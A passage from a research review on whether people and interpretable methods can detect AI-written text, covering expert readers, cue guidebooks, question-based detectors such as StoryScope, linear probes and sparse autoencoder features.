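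The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an AI article that they took for human. Individually they were less reliable, catching between 59% and 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagging between 1% and 12% of the human ones. Their errors seem to have been largely independent. If five readers with these detection rates made mistakes independently, a majority of them would miss about 0.8% of AI articles, close to the one in 150 that the experts missed. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its true false positive rate could still be up to about 2%.

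Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also looked for the upper limit of people's ability to detect AI text. Their 19 readers were students and researchers in language technology who judged texts in their native language. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, their average accuracy was 87.6%. Accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 100% on Russian news to 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects. Many tasks had only one reader, which makes it hard to separate the difficulty of the texts from the skill of the reader.

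### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results. For individual readers in Russell and colleagues' study, accuracy is the average of the share of human articles and the share of AI articles they judged correctly.

| Study | Readers | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Untrained | One short profile at a time | 50–52% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | One text at a time | about 59% |
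| Milička and colleagues | Czech speakers, no feedback | Pairs of 100-word passages | 55.4% |
| Milička and colleagues | Czech speakers, feedback after each pair | Pairs of 100-word passages | 65.1% |
| Russell and colleagues | Four non-experts | One article at a time | about 52% |
| Russell and colleagues | Five experts, average | One article at a time | 91% |
| Russell and colleagues | Five experts, majority vote | One article at a time | 99.7% |
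| Wang and colleagues | 19 specialists | Mostly pairs | 87.6% |

Some of the differences come from the task. It is easier to choose between two texts than to judge one alone, because the reader needs no fixed idea of how machine-like a text has to be. Suppose a reader's impressions of human and AI texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then:

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2)

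accuracy on single texts = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs gives a d of 1.63, which corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Wang and colleagues had readers judge single texts in only two of the tasks. The readers did no better than guessing on the Arabic tweets and were right 80% of the time on Russian academic summaries.

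Short texts also give both readers and detectors less evidence. But length, stakes and effort cannot explain the gap between experts and non-experts in Russell and colleagues' first test, because both groups read the same full-length articles, received the same pay and had to explain each verdict. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, paying for accuracy made no difference.

Russell and colleagues argue that frequent use of language models for writing makes people good at detecting AI text. However, half of the ten people they recruited for such experience failed the short test, so experience alone was not enough. The researchers chose the final panel for its high scores on the first 60 articles, which inflates the results for those articles but not for the other 240. The findings show that some people can detect AI text very well, but not how common such people are, even among professional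 editors.

The kind of experience may matter too. Milička and colleagues found that people who used AI frequently did no better than people who used it rarely. One of Russell and colleagues' non-experts also used several chatbots every day, but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. Editing AI prose requires closer attention to wording than asking a chatbot for information. This difference could explain the results, but there were too few readers to establish that it does. Outside an experiment, it is often unclear what kind of reader is judging the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, but does not determine whether the reviewers were right.

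Feedback helped readers in Milička and colleagues' study but not in Jakesch and colleagues', possibly because the AI texts differed. Milička and colleagues used GPT-4o, which has the recognisable style that post-training produces. Jakesch and colleagues used models customised to write profiles, which may have had less of that style, leaving readers with fewer consistent cues to learn.

### What experts say they notice

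Russell and colleagues' experts wrote a one-paragraph explanation for each article. GPT-4o then sorted the 1,500 explanations into categories the researchers had defined, and many fell into several. The table shows the six most prominent categories.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts look for in AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
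| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Patterns such as "not only … but also", and lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few or no errors |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike, and like the article itself |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation or irrelevant detail |

The non-experts were suspicious of any fancy word, while the experts knew which words models overuse. The non-experts also believed that people write more grammatically than AI, the same mistake that Jakesch and colleagues' participants made.

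The experts' mistakes fit the cues they cited, which suggests that their explanations had some connection with how they judged, although an explanation written after a verdict may be a rationalisation. One expert relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, which tends to use different words from ChatGPT. This reader wrongly flagged none of the human articles in the test with GPT-4o but 30% of those in the test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reader also caught fewer AI articles in the Claude test. Another expert treated informal language as a sign of a human writer. When OpenAI's o1-pro produced articles with contractions and slang, this expert caught only 16.7% of them and mentioned formality in two-thirds of the explanations, after not mentioning it in the two previous tests.

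Experts also missed cues that were easy to describe. Only one noticed that AI articles often reuse the same names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. The experts focused on different cues, which helps explain why their errors were so independent and why a combined list of their cues might be more useful than any one expert's.

### The guidebook test

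Russell and colleagues made such a list by paying each expert $45 to write down the clues they looked for. They arranged the answers into a guidebook with explanations and examples, then gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to judge the same 300 articles. In some versions of the test, the model had to explain its verdict as well as give one.

The articles came in five sets of 60. In the fifth, o1-pro wrote the AI articles to avoid the cues in the guidebook. The table shows that set separately and gives averages for the first four.

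| Judge | AI articles caught, first four sets | Human articles flagged, first four sets | AI articles caught, fifth set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, majority vote | 99.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Experts, individual average | 90.2% | 5.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 87.5% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only, with guidebook | 94.2% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 52.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
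| GPT-4o, with explanation and guidebook | 96.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Binoculars | 81.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Pangram | 100% | 0.8% | 90.0% |

On the first four sets, GPT-4o with the guidebook did as well as the average expert. Both scored 92.5%, averaging the shares of human and AI articles judged correctly, compared with 90.0% for Binoculars. But GPT-4o wrongly labeled more than a tenth of the human articles as AI, and it scored well below Pangram and the experts' majority vote. The guidebook also had an advantage on these sets, because the experts had already judged the same articles when they wrote down their clues.

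GPT-4o was already good at the task without the guidebook, so this result does not show that the experts' words conveyed their skill. When the model gave only a verdict, the guidebook raised its average accuracy from 90.0% to 92.1%. When it also had to explain itself, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 92.5%, but mainly because the request for an explanation had made it miss nearly half of the AI articles. OpenAI's o1 did worse with the guidebook. Giving only a verdict, it caught 58.3% of the AI articles instead of 74.2%, while its false positive rate fell from 5% to zero. The guidebook may therefore have changed how readily each model called a text AI more than it improved the model's ability to tell AI text from human text. The models produced labels rather than scores, so Russell and colleagues could not compare them at the same false positive rate.

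The fifth set shows the largest difference. GPT-4o with the guidebook caught one of the 30 AI articles, while the experts' vote caught all of them. GPT-4o was bound to struggle because the guidebook was fixed and these articles were written to avoid the cues it lists. The experts could look for new cues, and they explained their verdicts on these articles too. They noticed, for example, that the AI articles gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human articles did. Their success shows that their skill went beyond what the guidebook enabled GPT-4o to do, but it does not show that the rest of the skill was impossible to describe.

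A model with a guidebook might also do worse than an expert for more ordinary reasons. The experts may have left out cues they could have described if asked the right question. The model may be unable to judge a cue such as originality, even when it is clearly described. A list of cues also gives little guidance on how much weight each one deserves, or how to judge an article with a formulaic ending but lively quotations. A shortfall therefore shows only that this model did not reproduce the experts' skill using this list.

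### Giving readers the cues

Giving the guidebook to people who are poor at detecting AI text would test more directly whether the skill can be taught in words. Biederman and Shiffrar similarly gave novices a page about chicks. Russell and colleagues did not test their guidebook this way, but an earlier experiment did something similar with three cues.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, used a language model to propose hypotheses about how AI and human stories differ, drawing on labelled examples and research papers. To choose hypotheses for human readers, they removed each one in turn and kept the three whose absence most reduced the accuracy of a model using the full set:

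1. AI stories use more elaborate and descriptive language.
2. Human stories contain more errors and quirks of grammar and punctuation.
3. Human stories are more conversational, while AI stories are more formal and use fewer idioms.

They recruited 60 people online and randomly assigned them to work with or without the hypotheses. Each person judged 14 texts and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. On stories by GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 58.9% without the hypotheses and 73.1% with them. GLTR's coloured display had given its readers about the same gain. Participants reported using at least one hypothesis for 96% of the stories.

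This is the best evidence that a description can improve people's judgments. A description of a few sentences was enough, and people could check the cues just by reading. The second hypothesis also contradicts the common belief that errors are a sign of AI text, so some of the improvement may have come from dropping a bad cue rather than learning a new one.

The cues may not work as well on other kinds of text. The human stories came from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, where informal style is common, so the three hypotheses may partly describe the difference between Reddit and polished prose. Russell and colleagues used stories from the same forum in a pilot study and found many of the differences between the human and AI stories superficial. People wrote "u" for "you" or capitalized whole words, but nobody had asked the model to write like that.

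An earlier attempt to teach people the cues was less successful. In a 2021 study described by Milička and colleagues, Elizabeth Clark's team gave readers either written advice about which cues to trust or labelled examples with explanations. All the methods helped a little, but only the examples improved accuracy significantly. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, accuracy on text from GPT-3, an older model, reached only about 55% after training.

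People can also get better at detecting AI text through feedback alone. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants learned after each pair of passages which one was human, but received no advice about what to look for. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback did not improve. Feedback also made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

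Researchers could describe part of what readers learned, though the readers may not have realised that they were changing their approach. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. This assumption influenced the group that received feedback much less.

### Impressions that come before reasons

In *It's giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) asked 76 people to decide who or what had written a set of anonymous texts and then explain their decisions. They conclude that these decisions begin with a "felt sense", an impression triggered by something in the text and shaped by the reader's experience.

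When asked to explain this impression, participants gave a range of reasons, so they could at least partly put it into words. Explaining it also made some of them uncomfortable, because they noticed which qualities they were attributing to people and which to machines. Velasquez and Teston call this an "axiological crisis", meaning a crisis about values. For instance, someone who calls a text machine-like because it is plain and correct might realise what that implies about people who write that way. The study is about where readers' beliefs come from rather than how often they are right. Given Jakesch and colleagues' results, the reasons readers give when asked may be neither reliable signs of AI nor the real basis of their judgments.

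*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) appears to give direct evidence of a difference that readers perceive but researchers cannot measure. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available to help. Twelve had seen a warning that an AI detector would analyse their text. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which text a human had written. In 1,999 comparisons, the judges chose the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time.

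Tabach measured how much of each text matched the chatbot's answers, along with six features of style, including vocabulary, sentence length and the frequency of first-person pronouns and contractions. The two groups were much the same on all of these. Tabach concludes that the judges were responding to something that such measurements miss.

The evidence for this is weak. Tabach examined only six features, compared with El Attar and colleagues' 284, and none covers the judgments about originality, quotations or flow that Russell and colleagues' experts described. Tabach had only 41 texts, too few to test the features meaningfully, so the groups could still differ modestly despite their similarity. The effect is also small. Tabach calculates a probability of 0.0002 that it arose by chance, but the calculation treats the 1,999 choices as independent when they all concern the same 41 texts.

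One writer accounts for much of the result. This person saw the warning and wrote both pieces without messaging the chatbot, and judges chose them as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the preference for warned writers falls to 52.1%. By Tabach's method, a preference at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance between 7% and 8% of the time. Tabach says the two pieces have frequent contractions, personal phrasing and sentences of varied length. All of these are close to features on the list of six, but comparing group averages can easily hide what is distinctive about two texts.

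## Whether answers to questions can match an opaque detector

When GPT-4o used the expert guidebook, it weighted the cues itself. In a question-based detector, by contrast, a language model only answers narrow questions about a text, and a simple classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each answer. If such a detector did as well as an opaque one on the same texts, describable cues would be enough for the task, whether or not the opaque detector relies on them.

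### How a question-based detector works

Building one takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes a fixed list of questions, each with a limited set of answers.
2. A language model reads every text and answers every question.
3. A program turns the answers into numbers, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that each text becomes a list of numbers, or vector.
4. A classifier learns a weight for each number from texts whose origin is known.

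The table shows an invented detector with three questions. A "yes" points to AI if the question's weight is positive and to a human writer if it is negative.

| Question | Weight | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the narrator state the moral? | +1.4 | yes | no | yes |
| Is there a subplot? | −1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Does the story name a real book or author? | −1.2 | no | yes | no |
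| Total, with a starting value of +0.3 | | 1.7 | −1.9 | 0.7 |
| Score | | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The classifier adds the weights of all the "yes" answers to the starting value and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels stories A and C as AI-written. Anyone who doubts the verdict on story C can check the three answers against the text. If the story does mention a real author, the total falls to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, which reverses the verdict.

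A neural network still produces the answers to the questions, and nobody can follow how it produces each one. The detector is not opaque, though, because its score comes from answers a person can read and dispute.

### Questions in place of an embedding

The method comes from research on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, but people usually can't interpret the individual numbers. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, replaced those numbers with answers to yes/no questions. They used this method, QA-Emb, to predict brain activity in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner.

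GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Some of its instructions were to draw on neuroscience, and others were to look at examples from the stories. Two smaller models answered each question about the ten words before each moment in a story, and a linear model predicted the brain's response from the answers.

QA-Emb's predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured activity. That is low in absolute terms, but it was 26% better than an older readable method based on 985 word statistics, and 5% better than BERT. It fell 7% short of the best opaque embedding, which came from a Llama model. Many of the questions were unnecessary. For one listener, 29 questions were enough to beat the 985 word statistics.

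The answers themselves were less dependable. Benara and colleagues tested several answering models on 54 collections of texts, each with one question whose correct answers were known. The models did worst when asked whether a text was about mathematics research. The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and notation, so the models answered "yes" to most of them. Across all the texts for that question, they were correct about half the time.

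A language model asked to write questions also tends to produce generic ones that get the same answer for most texts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* with a method called CQG-MBQA. They grouped texts by meaning, then showed a language model texts from one group, from neighbouring groups and from elsewhere. The model had to write questions that got a "yes" only for texts in the first group.

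They illustrate the idea with animals. Asking whether an animal lives in water does not separate whales and dolphins from sharks, and asking whether it is a mammal does not separate them from giraffes. Asking whether it navigates by echolocation separates them from both. A program then tests each question on further texts:

quality = share of "yes" inside the group − share of "yes" outside it

If the answer to a question is "yes" for four of five texts inside the group and one of ten outside it, the question's quality is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The program keeps the best questions from each group and drops any that closely resemble one it has already kept.

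Using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model at the time, to answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would have cost about $245,000. CQG-MBQA instead trains a small network to imitate the language model's answers. The network's answers matched the model's 96% of the time, and the cost fell to about $41.

The table compares average results on three kinds of task, each scored out of 100. The second column shows results for questions written in the style of QA-Emb but answered by the same kind of small network.

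| Task | QA-Emb's way of writing questions | CQG-MBQA | Best opaque embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how similar two sentences are | 65.2 | 77.6 | 85.9 |
| Finding documents that match a query | 17.0 | 30.3 | 62.1 |
| Grouping texts by topic | 29.0 | 35.5 | 43.1 |

Better questions closed more than half of the gap on sentence similarity, and CQG-MBQA beat several older opaque embeddings, including BERT's. Scores on sentence similarity stopped improving at about 3,000 questions. CQG-MBQA remained far behind on document search, where even a standard word-matching formula scored 48.0.

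So many questions also make the result hard to read. To see why CQG-MBQA rated two sentences as similar, a person would have to go through an average of 449 questions that got a "yes" for both. Each question is clear, but few people would read the whole list. A detector should need fewer questions than a general embedding, because it has to make only one distinction.

### Describing how two models differ

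*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looked for differences in style between two language models and tested whether those differences revealed which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers to the same prompts and proposed contrasts, such as "formal" against "friendly". Two other models judged which answer in each pair was friendlier, more formal and so on. Each judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a judgment that changed with the order counted as a tie.

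The program discarded any contrast that the two judges hardly agreed on or that barely separated the models. It fitted a simple classifier to the remaining judgments, then showed GPT-4o the pairs that the classifier got wrong and asked it for contrasts it had missed. On conversations from a public website, the classifier identified which answer came from Llama 3 and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three, compared with 72% for a list of ten contrasts that GPT-4o had written without seeing any answers.

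Accuracy depended heavily on the models and the task. It was 71% for two models that summarised news, 97% for two that solved mathematics problems and 99% for two that described pictures. Much of the accuracy on mathematics came from formatting, because one of the two models put its steps under numbered headings.

Dunlap and colleagues also checked whether their program could find the differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones that 200 people had helped to identify. It found most of them, including ChatGPT's formality and the personal anecdotes in human answers. It missed that ChatGPT tends to make up facts and to stick closely to the question. Both are hard to notice from style alone, and noticing made-up facts requires knowing the real ones.

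VibeCheck shows that differences described in words can be strong evidence of authorship. It does not measure the gap in detection between these descriptions and an opaque detector, because Dunlap and colleagues did not train such a detector on the same answers.

### Where good questions come from

The three cues that helped readers in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from a larger set, which the researchers also tested on language models. A model received up to 20 hypotheses about how human and AI stories differ, picked out those relevant to a story and judged whether a human or an AI wrote it. This is closer to the guidebook test than to a classifier with fitted weights, but it lets researchers compare cues from different sources.

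Hypotheses drawn only from research papers were nearly worthless, with an accuracy of 49–54%. Hypotheses drawn from labelled stories reached 69–82%, even though the test stories came from a different model than the examples. To produce the second set, a program tested each hypothesis on labelled stories, collected the stories that several hypotheses misclassified, and had a language model write new hypotheses to cover them.

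*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them more strictly, using statistical tests. On stories from the same collection, GPT-4o was right 88.8% of the time using these hypotheses and 79.0% of the time when it reasoned about each story without them. The much smaller Qwen3-32B was right only 73.0% of the time using the hypotheses. The accuracy of a detector that relies on written cues is therefore limited by the model that applies them as well as by the cues.

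A clearly worded cue can still hold only in one dataset. Sengupta and colleagues give an example from speeches in the US Congress, where an earlier method had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" pointed to Republicans. But members of the majority party use the phrase most, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the pattern reversed.

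These methods also miss some useful cues. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on artificial datasets built from known rules. The best method recovered 93.8% of the rules in the simplest cases but 38.8% in the hardest.

### StoryScope: 304 questions about 61,608 stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between answers to questions and an opaque detector. It tested whether choices about plot, character and time could separate human from AI stories without using prose style.

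They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a large digital collection of published books. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each story into a writing prompt of at most 120 words that named its main characters or setting, and they added a target length. Five models then wrote a story from each prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Counting the original, this gave six versions of every story, apart from 24 refusals. The versions averaged 4,753 words.

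To find questions, the researchers set aside 100 prompts and their 600 stories. GPT-5.1 reduced each story to an outline covering ten aspects, including characters, events, setting, chronology and style. It then compared the six outlines for each prompt, without knowing who had written which story, and described how they differed. The outlines were meant to keep the comparison from focusing on wording, and they seem to have worked. When GPT-5.1 compared the full texts instead, more of the best questions were about style, and only six of the top 20 matched those found from outlines.

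GPT-5.1 next turned the differences into closed questions, one aspect at a time. Three rounds gave 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Of these, 44 have yes/no answers, and the others are answered with a category, a rating or a choice of several options. For example, one rating question is how explicitly the story states its themes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story, again one aspect at a time. When given all 304 at once, it skipped nearly a third of them. The answers cost about $1,600, or less than three cents per story. The final classifier was XGBoost, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike the invented detector above, it can give an answer more or less weight depending on the other answers.

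### How reliable the answers were

Russell and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash five times on the same stories to see whether its answers changed. Agreement between runs was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, so two people answered 240 of the same items, drawn from 12 stories. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance:

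kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people gave the same answer 76.9% of the time. Chance would have produced about 11% agreement, so kappa was (0.769 − 0.11) / 0.89, or 0.74. Kappa was higher between the model and each person, at 0.91 and 0.77.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Flash read the questions much as people do, though 12 stories is a small sample. But the questions leave a lot of room for judgment, since two careful readers disagreed on nearly a quarter of the answers.

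### How close the questions came

The classifiers labeled 8,262 stories from prompts not used in training. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for separating human from AI stories and for identifying which of the six sources wrote a story. ModernBERT is a neural network that Russell and colleagues fine-tuned on the training stories. The 144 stylometric features include sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words such as "the".

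| Detector | Human or AI | Which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 257 narrative questions | 93.2 | 68.4 |
| All 304 questions, narrative and style | 96.0 | 77.3 |
| 39 style questions | 85.8 | 60.4 |
| 30 core questions | 84.8 | 46.5 |
| ModernBERT | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 144 stylometric features | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Frequencies of 5,000 words and word pairs | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Binoculars | 55.9 | not tested |

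Questions about narrative alone did well, and adding questions about style raised the score. All 304 questions together scored only 3.9 macro-F1 points below ModernBERT, but the scores imply about 180 wrong labels with the questions and about five with ModernBERT. The full set of questions mislabeled roughly 8% of the human stories as AI, and the narrative questions alone mislabeled 11%. A publisher would need a stricter threshold to reject manuscripts on that basis.

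ModernBERT also received far less text, at most 512 tokens of each story (less than a tenth of the average length), while Gemini 3 Flash received the whole story.

Detectors based on stylometric features and word frequencies, which a person can define and a program can count, also beat the questions and almost matched ModernBERT. Dugan and colleagues report that readable detectors based on such measurements normally perform much worse than neural networks, so the human and AI stories in this collection may be unusually easy to tell apart. Even so, Binoculars scored 55.9, the same as a classifier that used only the length of each story.

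Length does not explain the result for the questions. Human stories were longer on average, but the narrative classifier again scored 93.2 on a subset in which human and AI stories had similar lengths. Its score barely changed when Russell and colleagues removed the prompts for which a model had reproduced passages from the original story. Across six common genres, differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

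### What the most useful questions ask

Russell and colleagues repeated their analysis on 50 resampled sets of stories. The 30 core questions are those that mattered consistently across these sets and on which all five models differed from people in much the same way. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash gave certain answers.

| Answer | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Characters' emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations or metaphors | 38% | 81% |
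| The narrator comments on the themes | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The story refers to other works by name | 47% | 24% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

A reader could check any of these, but none is reliable alone. A detector that flagged every story whose emotions are mainly bodily would catch 81% of the AI stories and wrongly flag 38% of the human ones. Combining answers helps. If the first three answers in the table were independent, all three would occur in 49% of AI stories and 11% of human ones.

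The answers are not fully independent, because a story with a single, tidy plot often also has few subplots and an explicit theme. Russell and colleagues saw this overlap when they left out one aspect of narrative at a time. Questions about characters were the most useful, with a macro-F1 of 80.2 alone, but removing them from the narrative set lowered its score by only 1.2 points.

### Which model wrote the story

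Identifying the source was much harder for the question-based classifiers. With all 304 questions, macro-F1 was 77.3, more than 22 points below ModernBERT but well above the roughly 17 expected from guessing. Most errors confused one AI model with another. With narrative questions alone, the scores were 89 for human stories, 77 for Claude, 73 for GPT-5.4, and 55–60 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi.

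Some models had recognisable habits. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any others, and gossip drove the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44–55% elsewhere. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi mostly made similar choices about plot and character. Their wording must still have differed, since a classifier using only the frequencies of words and word pairs identified which model wrote a story almost every time.

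If the narrative questions measure storytelling, editing a story's prose should have little effect on a classifier that uses them. Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and similar habits of style. The narrative classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. They report no scores for ModernBERT or the word counts on the edited stories, so the test does not show that questions withstand such edits better than other detectors do.

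### How far the result carries

The line between narrative and style is also debatable. Russell and colleagues counted a question as narrative if it was mainly about content, so they included one on how densely a story describes sights, sounds and smells. The largest difference among the core questions is in whether fear appears as a tightening chest or simply as "afraid", which many readers would call style. The score of 93.2 therefore does not come from plot and structure alone.

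The prompts may have created some of the differences. Gemini wrote them under instructions to convey each story's theme. One prompt, based on a story about a scientist who identifies burned remains, included the question of how the work changes her view of the living and the dead. A model that follows such a prompt is likely to spell out the theme and end with a new understanding, both of which are among the core signs of an AI story. The human authors were not working from such a summary. Repeating the test with prompts that give only a setting and a situation would show how much this matters.

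The questions also came from comparing the same five models that the classifier had to recognise. Keeping the 100 prompts separate prevents the classifier from benefiting from particular stories, but not from habits peculiar to those models. Russell and colleagues did not test a model that was not used to find the questions. They expect narrative habits to last longer than favourite words, because changing them means restructuring a story, but they have no results from later generations of models. ModernBERT and the word counts had the same advantage, since they were also trained on stories by all five models. The comparison between detectors is therefore fair, even if every score overstates how well the detectors would do on new models.

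All the human stories come from one collection of published books, and most had presumably been edited. The collection includes works by Poe, Dickens and Conan Doyle, so some of the contrast may be between older and modern fiction, as with the novels in Jabarian and Imas's audit. The answers might be quite different for amateur stories.

Most of the questions make sense only for long fiction, because a product review has no subplots and a 300-word essay has little room for flashbacks. Using the method on such texts would require searching for new questions.

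## Whether the features inside a detector can be described in words

The StoryScope questions came from a language model that compared stories, so they could cover only the differences that model identified. Researchers can also examine the internal states of a neural network that separates AI text from human text. These states are long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. If researchers can split them into parts and describe each part, they may find cues that nobody thought to ask about.

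### A single direction

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to test whether they contain some information. Researchers run labelled texts through the network without changing it, record its states and fit a weight to each number. Together the weights define a direction, and a text's score is how far its state extends along it:

score = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

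Here h is the state and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose each state had only two numbers and the direction were (0.8, 0.6). A text with the state (3, 1) would score 3.0, and one with the state (1, 2) would score 2.0, so a threshold of 2.5 would separate them. In Llama-3-8B, an open language model, each state has 4,096 numbers.

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran human and AI versions of Wikipedia text through that model, which they did not train for detection. They plotted the model's internal states along the two directions in which they varied most. The two groups overlapped in the first layer, but from about the sixth of the 32 layers a straight line could largely separate them. Other kinds of writing gave the same pattern. Classifiers that can draw curved boundaries were less accurate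 than straight-line ones on both familiar and unfamiliar text, so the boundary seems to be close to straight.

Quaremba and colleagues' best probe, which averages the scores from all layers, matched or beat 16 other detectors in each of 16 tests. When trained only on other writing tasks, it detected AI-written opening paragraphs with an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for a fine-tuned neural network. It came close to its full accuracy with between 10 and 100 labelled examples. Directions learned from different datasets were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks. The researchers do not claim to have found a universal "AI direction", because the human and AI texts may differ in other ways that the states also record.

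A single direction inside a detector can be the sum of a hundred slight differences in style, so it need not correspond to a single cue. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) built a detector from one direction per layer. They report that the directions match recognisable features of vocabulary and style, but also carry a substantial signal beyond their hand-picked surface features. That extra signal might be impossible to describe, or it might consist of ordinary features missing from their list. A probe cannot settle this, because it finds the signal without separating it into individual features.

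### Splitting a state into features

Looking at the numbers in a state one by one does not help much either, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites these states as many features, few of them active at once. Its first half, the encoder, turns a state x into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros. Its second half, the decoder, uses z to rebuild the state as closely as it can, giving x̂. In one common version, training minimises

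loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt state. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The reason for favoring few features, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that a large collection of texts involves many concepts but a single passage involves only a few. One feature they cite responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

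The features come without names. To label one, a program collects snippets of text in which the feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and a language model writes a short description of what activates it. Since a model will produce a plausible description of almost anything, a second step tests the description. In the version that Dugan and colleagues used, a model receives the description and 50 snippets and predicts how strongly the feature is active in each. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels.

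Suppose five snippets have true levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model guesses 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4. Two guesses are off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2:

score = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9

A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guesses unrelated to the true levels score about 0. Every snippet has highlighted words, which makes the test easier because the model never has to find the cue in unhighlighted text. The highlighted words are those on which the feature was most active or, if it was inactive, one word chosen at random.

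Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. In an earlier study of 113 classification tasks, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the network's own states. This is expected, because a state rebuilt from those features holds less information than the original. An AI-text detector may therefore lose some accuracy when its states are split into features, before anyone tries to describe them.

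### Conflicting descriptions of the same feature

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) applied ready-made autoencoders to Gemma 2, the language model that Dugan's team later fine-tuned. They added up each feature's activity over a whole text and trained a classifier on the totals. This classifier did better on the COLING benchmark than one using the network's averaged states. The totals may have had an unfair advantage, though, because they grow with text length, and some of the older models in COLING write much shorter texts than the rest.

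Kuznetsov and colleagues interpreted the most useful features by reading the texts in which each was most active. They also strengthened or weakened a feature while Gemma 2 was writing and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed. For two features that worked across many models and kinds of text, they compared the results with labels from a public database.

| Feature | Texts in which it is most active | Effect of strengthening it | Database label |
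|---|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Misplaced symbols and numbers, such as a list that runs on to "90)" with no entries | Overly complex sentences | Mathematical expressions |
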